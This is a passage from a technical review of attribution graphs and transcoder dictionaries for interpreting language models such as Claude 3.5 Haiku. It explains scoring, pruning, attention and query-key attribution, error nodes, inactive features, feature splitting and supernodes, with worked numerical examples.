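In the small graph, the replacement score is the token's share of the influence, 0.75. The completeness score looks at each node separately. It asks what fraction of the node's input comes from anything other than an error node, and then averages these fractions, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In the small graph the fractions are 1 for A, 2/3 for B and 1 for the logit. With weights of 0.75 for each feature and 1 for the logit itself, the completeness score is

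(0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 2.5 = 0.9

Completeness is usually higher than the replacement score. Draye and colleagues, for instance, report completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8. This is because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, tracing back two steps retains 0.8² = 64% of the influence, and four steps retains 41%.

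For the same reason, cross-layer features raise the replacement score much more than the completeness score. Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". Completeness was 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with PLTs, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length 7 made up only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. Shorter paths leave fewer places for errors to enter, but the language model itself may take more steps.

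The scores also depend on how many features are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several CLTs on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and scored them on the same 100 prompts. A JumpReLU version like that of Ameisen and colleagues left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, while a version that always keeps the ten strongest features in each layer left 28%. The JumpReLU version still had a slightly higher replacement score (0.589 against 0.577). Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its having more active features (452 per token against 360), which give influence more routes around the error nodes. Their own method also keeps 360 features per token but chooses them across all layers at once, so layers that are hard to reconstruct can have more. It scored 0.617, so better reconstruction does seem to raise the score when the number of features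 is fixed.

An attribution graph can get a perfect replacement score without any dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, and a graph that includes all of them scores 1.0 because nothing is missing, even though many of the neurons have no clear meaning. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from the Gemma Scope collection scored higher than the same number of neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features did not. A replacement score measures how much of the computation the nodes cover, so it is informative only if we also know how many nodes there are and how well people can interpret them.

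The Neuronpedia website uses the same names for narrower measures. According to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the site's scores for a subgraph count only influence that passes through features the user has grouped. A low score may just mean that the user selected few features.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

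Ameisen and colleagues say that these thresholds are arbitrary. They chose them by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and getting a readable graph. They show how much the choice matters for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness scores below count the removed nodes as errors.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
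|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Other papers use different thresholds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* keeps the features that hold 95% of the influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. A feature missing from a published graph may therefore have been active and had some effect, and might well have appeared at a different threshold.

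Pruning can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. In the small graph, the token, A and B each have an influence of 0.75, and the error node has 0.25. If we keep the smallest set of nodes that holds at least 80% of the total influence of 2.5, we remove the error node. The pruned graph then shows an unbroken path from the token through A and B to the logit, although a quarter of the influence on the logit started at the error node.

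### Reading a graph: an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". They made up the organisation, so the model can't have memorised its acronym and has to assemble the letters from the name. "DAG" is a single token, so the model has to produce all three letters at once.

The graph is easiest to read backwards from the output. The "DAG" logit has a positive edge from "say DAG", a feature that promotes that token. "Say DAG" has positive edges from features that each promote one letter in one place of the acronym, and these get their input from features that are active on the words of the title. The three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". For example, the path from "Analytics" goes through "say _A" and "say DA_" to "say DAG", where the underscore stands for any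 letter. The word features are active at the positions of their words and the "say" features at the end of the prompt, so the edges between them pass through attention heads.

Each label covers a supernode, a group of features that Ameisen and colleagues put together by hand. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features.

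Each group of word features also has an edge directly to the logit, outside the three paths. This edge represents an effect that attention heads carry to the output without any further feature. Other features, which represent being inside an acronym or following an N at the start of one, also support "DAG" and help explain why the model continues the acronym at all.

"National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model must somehow take into account that the N is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns, which determine the words the model looks back at. The graph can't confirm this because the attention patterns are frozen.

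To test the three paths, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside 18L itself. They reversed the sign of one group's activations, kept the attention patterns fixed, and measured the other groups and the output. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. "Say DA_" became weaker both when they suppressed "Digital" and when they suppressed "Analytics", as it should if it combines the two letters. The effect on the first group downstream is weak evidence because the experiment and the graph use the same decoder and encoder vectors, so they are almost certain to agree there. The effects further downstream, on "say DAG" and the logit, are a stronger test.

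In the graph, the "say" features on the path from "Analytics" are in layer 13 and later, so most of the word's effect on the output should depend on those layers. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues held the MLP outputs up to some layer at precomputed values that included the change to "Analytics", and let the model run freely from there. The effect on the "DAG" logit levelled off when they stopped holding the outputs before layer 13. It shrank when they stopped later, because the "say" features could no longer respond to the change.

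The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" made little difference to the logit, and "say _A" had a clear effect only when the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. This is partly because "say _A" consists of a single feature, while "say D_" has six. How important a step looks in such an experiment therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers included in its group.

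### Weights that hold across prompts

A different title would need a new graph, but the encoder and decoder vectors would stay the same, and they determine part of every edge. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight. Between a feature s and a later feature t, it is

V(s→t) = [dₛ(ℓₛ) + … + dₛ(ℓₜ − 1)] · eₜ

For the layer-1 and layer-3 features in the earlier example, the virtual weight V is (1, 1) · (1, 2) = 3, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the edge weight of 6. If we could read the virtual weights between all features, we would have something like a wiring diagram that is valid for every prompt. It would still be incomplete, because it would leave out everything that attention carries between positions.

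The main difficulty is interference. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, far more than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In the pentagon from the first section, a feature that writes one corner's direction has a virtual weight of 0.31 to a feature that reads the neighbouring one, even if the two properties never occur together. In that case the weight has no effect on any real text, because the target is never active when the source is, but you can't tell this from the weight alone.

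Interference also produces very large weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They also took 1,000 features involved in addition and checked which of their connections ever joined two active features in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest 0.0001% of weights, a substantial proportion never joined two active features. Some of these pairs may be active together in text outside the sample, so the proportion of weights that are never used could be lower.

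One remedy is to combine the weights with statistics on which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) as

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of s, with more weight on tokens where t is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, it is zero and the connection disappears. Ranked by TWERA, the connections of the game-name feature made much more sense. But the statistics can outweigh the weights. Suppose one pair of features has a virtual weight of 1, and the source's activation is 1 whenever the target is active. Its TWERA is 1. Another pair with a virtual weight of only 0.1 and a source activation of 20 gets 2. Ameisen and colleagues did find many tiny weights with high TWERA values. The measure also fails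 for suppression: if one feature always keeps another from becoming active, the two are never active together, and TWERA gives a decisive connection a value of zero.

The other remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret. Features for a particular number feed into features for a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These feed into features for a property of the sum, such as ending in 5. The feature for sums ending in 5 also receives input from the feature for numbers ending in 7 and 8. The graph for the single prompt "calc: 36+59=" has the same structure.

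The combination features are necessary because the contributions of incoming edges are added together. Suppose a feature gets its input directly from the two numbers and should be active whenever they add up to 5. Its pre-activation must exceed the threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their two pre-activations have the same total as before. At least one of them must therefore also exceed the threshold, although neither pair adds up to 5. A feature can't detect a sum in one step without such mistakes, so it has to build on features that have already combined the two numbers.

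Arithmetic is an unusually favourable case for interpreting features, because researchers can plot a feature's activation for every possible pair of numbers and see exactly what it responds to. Ameisen and colleagues still mislabelled several addition features when they first judged them from examples of ordinary text. For example, they thought a feature for the combination of 6 and 9 was for sums that end in 5. Outside arithmetic, they found most connections across prompts hard to understand.

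## What the graph leaves unexplained

In the acronym example, "National" may have affected the model's output more than its low influence in the graph suggests. A word or concept can affect the output even if it is weak in an attribution graph or missing from it. It may change which tokens the attention heads attend to, the dictionary may have no feature for it, or other features may have kept its feature inactive.

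### Why the model looked where it did

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with attention using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model took the name from the one place where it occurs, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than "visiting".

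Researchers already knew a likely answer from much smaller models. These contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and the head attends to "Sally" because it came after the earlier "Aunt". Older methods could find this mechanism in models with only two attention layers, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be seen as a step backwards in this case.

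In other cases the missing part is harder to guess. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to the "B" token and to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". A model that always picked the second option could produce much the same graph. They then searched outside the graph and found three features that are active on the correct options of multiple-choice questions. Their interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

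The researchers who developed attribution graphs report that frozen attention patterns make the graph essentially useless for many prompts, and that they focused on case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. The published examples are therefore a favourable selection, and we can't infer from them how often a graph would be informative for an arbitrary prompt.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

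A partial repair came four months later from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's query and key are linear functions of the residual stream at their positions, so the attention score (their dot product, before softmax) is

s = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that is looking, x_k is the residual stream at the position it may look at, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector as long as the other stays the same. The next step is to write both vectors in terms of the features of an SAE trained on the residual stream at that layer:

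x_q = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + b + e_q

x_k = Σⱼ cⱼuⱼ + b + e_k

Here aᵢ and cⱼ are the activations at the two positions, the u's are decoder vectors, b is the dictionary's constant, and e_q and e_k are its errors. Multiplying out gives

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (uᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms that contain b, e_q or e_k

Each term of the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar formula, with the usual division by the square root of the head's dimension. It separates the bracketed part, which depends only on the weights, from the activations, which depend on the prompt.

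Suppose that one head computes a score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and that three terms matter:

- The query side has an "Aunt" feature with activation 2, and the key side has a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with activation 3. Their weight is 0.5, so they contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.
- The key side also has a "first name" feature with activation 1. Its weight with the "Aunt" feature is 0.2, which contributes 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4.
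- The constant on the query side has a weight of 0.6 with the "first name" feature, which contributes 0.6.

The score for "Sally" is 4. If the only other candidate is "visiting", with a score of 1, softmax gives "Sally" 95% of the attention. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, the score for "Sally" would fall to 1 and its share of the attention to 50%.

In practice the lists are much longer. If 100 features are active at each position, the list for a single head and one pair of positions contains 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

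### Finding the heads that matter

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head contributed to the edge we want to explain. In a graph built from transcoders, a contribution can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers. If each layer has 16 heads, the contribution has 17 options at each layer, because it can pass through any one head or bypass them all. Over five layers, that gives 17⁵ routes, or about 1.4 million, even ignoring the choice of positions in between.

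Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so they can calculate each head's share of it, called its head loading. But edges now also pass through the model's own MLP layers, which are nonlinear, so an edge measured on one prompt may not hold on another. Transcoders were meant to remove this problem. Kamath and colleagues also tried dictionaries that would have let them keep the transcoders, but the errors added up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

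### What query-key attribution found

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name, with attention scores that come mainly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed only the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the important heads' input at "Sally". Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because heads in later layers compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

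In the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant heads tend to attend to options marked by "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and report that the experiments support the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed something similar but had no way to check it.

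When a model was asked to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it worked out the colour of a banana and compared it with the colour in the question. In the graph for "yellow", features on "banana" fed into a "plausible properties" feature, while in the graph for "red" they fed into a "discordant statements" feature. Nothing about the "banana" features explained this difference. It came from the attention heads, one group of which attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads can't show this. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, although Kamath and colleagues regard their account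 of what the heads check as preliminary.

### What query-key attribution cannot reach

The method explains the score at each position, but the attention a position receives also depends on the scores at other positions. If "visiting" in the example above also had a score of 4, "Sally" would receive only half of the attention, even though the three contributions to its score would be the same. The contributions at every position are available, including negative ones, but a researcher has to look through them by hand to find out why a head attended little to other positions.

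The effect of position is also hard to explain. Many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position, so the attention score contains information that isn't in the residual stream. If a text mentions several people with titles, each name should attend to the title just before it. Kamath and colleagues leave open how this works.

They also name each head after its role on one prompt, though they don't expect that to be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining attention heads over a wide range of text, which should make such labels easier to check.

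Other researchers have tried to simplify attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to have sparse attention. On ten pruned attribution graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs (pairs of positions) and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. This makes the graphs easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. Using them to explain the original GPT-2's answers would require showing that the extra training left the mechanism intact. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It splits a head's query-key space into a few interpretable parts without a feature dictionary, which avoids the error terms a dictionary introduces.

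### Where tracing stops at an error node

Those error terms limit the explanation even in the examples that worked. The World War II graph suggests that the "correct answer" features on "1945" combine features for that year with features for the end of the war in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not work out how, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens. So we know roughly how Haiku finds the option marked as correct, but much less about how it recognises that 1945 is the right year.

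In the graph, an error node is a starting point, like a token of the prompt. But the part of the MLP output that it represents did have causes in the language model, because the MLP computed it from the same residual stream as the rest of its output.

Even with the best dictionary in the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, an average of about 38% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. Some prompts are far worse. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for a macro that searches for passwords, with scrambled letters and random capitals in most of the words, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal are active where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what the model recognised in those words that led it to refuse.

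Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the dictionary did badly because the prompt is so unlike typical text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained a small GPT-2 and a set of SAEs on children's stories without typos, then added one typo to a growing share of the words. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more SAE features were active in layer 6 than on clean text, and they report that unusual inputs often raise the reconstruction error as well. Typos in exam questions also activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model infers spurious concepts from such text. But in the small experiment neither the model nor the SAEs had been trained on typos, so some of the extra features may be active only because the dictionary is reconstructing an unfamiliar vector from the features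 it has. In either case, the graph for a garbled prompt contains more features and leaves more unexplained.

### What the errors contain

If errors consisted only of concepts that the dictionary has no features for yet, larger dictionaries would gradually remove them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this is true for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. If an SAE has no feature for Dallas, its reconstruction lacks the Dallas direction whenever the concept is present, and the missing part is proportional to the concept's strength. A fixed matrix applied to the original activation can therefore recover the missing part, at least approximately. Engels and colleagues fitted the best such matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others.

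The matrix predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. We would expect missing features to produce this linear part. The rest is called nonlinear error. In the middle layers studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided that the number of active features did not change. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

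They then trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. These differences are modest but consistent with the scaling result. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear part is not just harmless noise. Ameisen and colleagues attribute their own errors partly to dictionaries that are too small. If the findings of Engels and colleagues apply to those errors too, dictionary size explains only some of them.

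A more specialised dictionary can reduce the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose SAEs did, and that a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. This helps someone studying medical prompts, but it offers little help with a garbled request that nobody anticipated. Researchers could also give error nodes some inputs. Engels and colleagues tried to predict an SAE's error from the dictionary outputs of the components just before it, and explained at most about a tenth of it.

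An error's size is also an unreliable guide to its effect. Engels and colleagues cite Gurnee's finding that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this gap disappears when the random changes point along the difference between two real activations, so SAE errors may not be unusual in themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that in circuits built from SAE features, removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

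There is much less direct evidence about transcoder errors. Because a transcoder imitates a nonlinear layer, dividing its error into linear and nonlinear parts may not mean the same thing as it does for an SAE. Results also conflict on which kind of dictionary is more accurate. According to the survey, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in one study of GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but in the Gemma Scope release they did worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in all six layers compared.

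### Features that stayed inactive

Even a dictionary without errors would leave out causes that consist in a feature being inactive. If you ask Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". If you ask about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises that it can't find a record of him. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this difference to a circuit that Anthropic's researchers found in a companion study of Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress this group. Haiku therefore answers "Basketball" partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive.

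Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. It receives 3 from features for the conversation format and −4 from a "known entity" feature, so its pre-activation is −1 and it stays inactive. Its outgoing edges would all be zero, so the graph leaves out both the feature and the −4 edge into it. If the "known entity" feature has no other effect on the output, its influence score is zero and pruning removes it too. Yet without the "known entity" feature, the "can't answer" feature would have an activation of 3 and would push Haiku towards an apology.

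Researchers can easily compute the incoming edges of an inactive feature, because its pre-activation is a sum of contributions whether or not it reaches the threshold. They can therefore add such a feature to the graph if they suspect it matters, but it is hard to choose which one to add from tens of millions of inactive features.

To narrow the search, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the name was known, and looked at features active in at least one prompt of a pair. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin and inactive or weaker for Jordan. Adding these features to the Jordan graph revealed the negative edges from the known-entity features. Strengthening "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. However, activating "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to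 produce a refusal, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

The same mechanism may account for some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because Haiku had learned his name but not his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer.

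Comparing prompts works only if the researcher already has an idea of what to vary. Comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts reveals features that respond to whether a name is familiar, but not features that are inactive on both. Needing a hypothesis removes some of the appeal of attribution graphs, which let researchers explore a computation without one. Ameisen and colleagues suggest using a single prompt instead, ablating its active features one at a time and recording which inactive features switch on. This would miss any feature that remains suppressed after any one ablation. If two "known entity" features each contributed −4 in the example above, the pre-activation would be −5, and removing one of them would raise it only to −1, leaving the feature inactive.

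### Claims that the graph cannot support

The World War II graph supports the claim that Haiku took the letter B from the second option but, since attention patterns are frozen, not the claim that Haiku chose this option because 1945 is correct. A word with a low influence score may also have been important, because it may have determined where the model attended.

Because of error nodes, an attribution graph can't support most claims that a model did *not* do something. If a graph contains no feature for a reasoning step, that step may still have taken place in the part of the MLP outputs that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. For example, the graph for the scrambled request can't establish whether Haiku understood any of the request before refusing, even though the features alone might suggest that it didn't.

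A graph limited to active features also can't explain why an expected response didn't occur. If a model complies with a harmful request, the features that normally produce a refusal may have received no input because the model didn't recognise the harm, or other features may have suppressed them. In both cases, the refusal features have zero activation and therefore no node in the graph.

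## Whether one feature stands for one concept

Even an active refusal feature tells us about refusal only if it really stands for refusal. The same holds for every labelled node. An arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" explains the language model's answer only if the first feature stands for Texas and the second really promotes "Austin". This way of reading a graph depends on four premises:

- The concepts that a model uses are single directions.
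- The dictionary has a feature for each concept that matters.
- The texts that activate a feature show what it does downstream.
- Learned features are better units of explanation than the model's own neurons.

Training guarantees none of these, because it rewards only a close match with few active features.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

A feature computes a single number, which suits a concept that is present to some degree, such as Texas, better than it suits a quantity. Suppose a model tracks how many characters the current line contains by storing the count as the strength of one direction. A feature that reads this direction can detect "at least 40 characters", because its dot product grows with the count, but no threshold would make it active at 40 and inactive at 80.

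Placing the counts along a curve solves this problem. If a count of k characters is at an angle of 2k degrees on a circle, 0 characters is the vector (1, 0) and 45 characters is (0, 1). A feature whose encoder vector points to 80° is then most active at 40 characters. With a threshold of 0.94, it is active from roughly 30 to 50 characters, and other features can cover other stretches of the curve.

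Researchers at Anthropic found a representation of this kind in October 2025 while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The character count lies on a curve in a space of several dimensions, and a family of features divides the curve into overlapping stretches. A graph would therefore contain a few neighbouring features, such as "about 40 characters" and "about 45 characters", and someone who reads them as separate concepts would miss that both represent the character count. Operations are also harder to see in a graph, because rotating the whole curve is one simple geometric step but appears as many edges between ranges of counts.

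Ameisen and colleagues compare their arithmetic features with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from the vectors that represent whole numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found low-dimensional subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, and a model restricted to these subspaces kept much of its ability to add. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high-precision and low-precision versions of this method. They concede that features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of their roughly periodic features could be artefacts of a periodic representation. But the subspaces don't account for some important features, such as one for sums that start with 95, which can't be described in terms of periodic functions.

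Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite a finding by Bhalla and colleagues that SAEs can capture a curved representation in two ways. Either a group of features spans the space that contains the representation, or each feature covers one region of the representation. In both cases the dictionary contains the information, but the concept corresponds to a group of features, and someone has to notice that they belong together.

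### A thousand animals or fifty attributes

Even if every concept is a single direction, one dictionary may be unable to represent them all properly. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a model has a thousand animal concepts, each with its own direction, in a subspace of only fifty dimensions. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace, so each animal is also a combination of attributes. Some circuits read animal directions, for example to look up a fact about elephants. Others read attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal could trouble someone with allergies.

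The activation vector x can then be written in two ways:

x = Σ over animals i of cᵢfᵢ = Σ over attributes j of bⱼgⱼ

Here the f's and g's are directions, and the c's and b's are strengths. Each sum equals x, so adding the two gives 2x. A dictionary with all 1,050 directions could still rebuild x, for instance by halving every strength, but its activations would differ from the values the model's circuits read. If the dictionary contains only animals, a circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand features, while if it contains only attributes, the circuit for elephant facts has connections to fifty.

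Several commenters objected that the attributes are the real units in this model and that the animals are just frequent combinations of them. For example, the model could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq answered that some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and that those circuits would be very hard to recognise in a graph made only of attributes.

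Defenders of attribution graphs have two further replies. The first is that a single prompt usually mentions only one or two animals, so a circuit that reads size would have one or two animal features feeding into it. The thousand connections would appear only in a wiring diagram for all prompts. The second is that a transcoder doesn't have to rebuild its input, so one feature can read the elephant direction and another the furriness direction from the same vector, both at full strength. But the conflict also arises in the output, because the features' outputs have to add up to the output of the MLP layer.

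The thought experiment proves only that such a model is possible. Bushnaq guesses that real models often work this way, because he sees little reason for separate circuits to share one set of directions.

### Features that are narrower than the concept

When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, the missing part goes into an error node, so a reader can at least see that something is unexplained. It is harder to notice when the dictionary covers a concept but divides it in an unexpected way.

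Ameisen and colleagues tested this with "say" features like those in the acronym graph. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

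A larger dictionary can replace one general feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Each narrow feature has a decoder vector that fits its own contexts more closely. If only one of them is active at a time, the sparsity penalty stays the same while the reconstruction error falls.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US cities and another for New York. Each strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, so having both active on "New York" adds about 2λ. If the decoder vector of the New York feature also includes the direction for US cities, that feature can represent both concepts and add only about λ. Training therefore favours keeping the general feature inactive on "New York". Ameisen and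 colleagues describe the typical result as a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

Absorption can mislead someone reading a graph. On a prompt about New York, the graph would contain no "US city" node, even if the residual stream carried that information and later layers used it. The reader might conclude that the model reached its answer without representing New York as a US city.

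Feature splitting might be less of a problem in smaller dictionaries, but they also capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a hierarchical dictionary, in which general and specific features can coexist. One candidate is the Matryoshka SAE, a set of nested dictionaries in which each smaller one must also reconstruct the activations by itself.

The narrow features may be right. The model may have several quite different mechanisms for saying "during", and "say during" may be a category that fits how people think better than how the model works, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. This explanation would be more convincing if every dictionary divided the concept in the same way, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs learn different features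 in different training runs. They want researchers to report consistency across runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If one run split "during" by historical period and another by grammatical context, we would have little reason to attribute either division to the language model.

### Supernodes and the judgement they require

Researchers deal with feature splitting by manually grouping related features into a supernode, which they treat as one step of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the three features for "Digital" in the acronym example. Because contributions add up, an edge between supernodes can be the sum of the edges between their members. But opposing effects partly cancel in that sum. If one member contributes 2 to a later feature and another contributes −1.5, the supernode seems to have a weak effect of 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer to group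 features that promote one another and whose downstream effects have the same sign.

Otherwise, the researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. They group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features, one of which is more strongly active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers include that feature because it shares the one aspect that matters for this prompt. This is sensible, but it means that the label describes the role they assign to the group on that prompt and may not describe any single member.

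Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge how coherent their supernodes are rather than measuring it. They admit that grouping features by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Manual grouping also makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts, since a different subset of the "say during" features may be active each time. They tried to automate this by clustering features according to their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed.

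*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces the researcher's judgement with explicit rules. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them with a similar structure. The method records where each feature from the graph is most active on these probe prompts. Fixed thresholds then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting a family of words, representing a relation, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

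The probe prompts help clarify a feature's role when a single prompt leaves it unclear. In the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature of Gemma-2-2B peaks on "is", so it could be detecting that word. On the probe prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". The rules therefore label it "say capital".

The method placed 458 of this graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the other state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of all 2,450 pairs of states. The success rate was 0.7% with random features from the same layers and 4.2% with the most influential features, whatever their label. In tests on other kinds of questions, the method's success rate was 77.8% for who wrote a book, 41.7%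 for who founded a company, and 18.9% for painters' first names.

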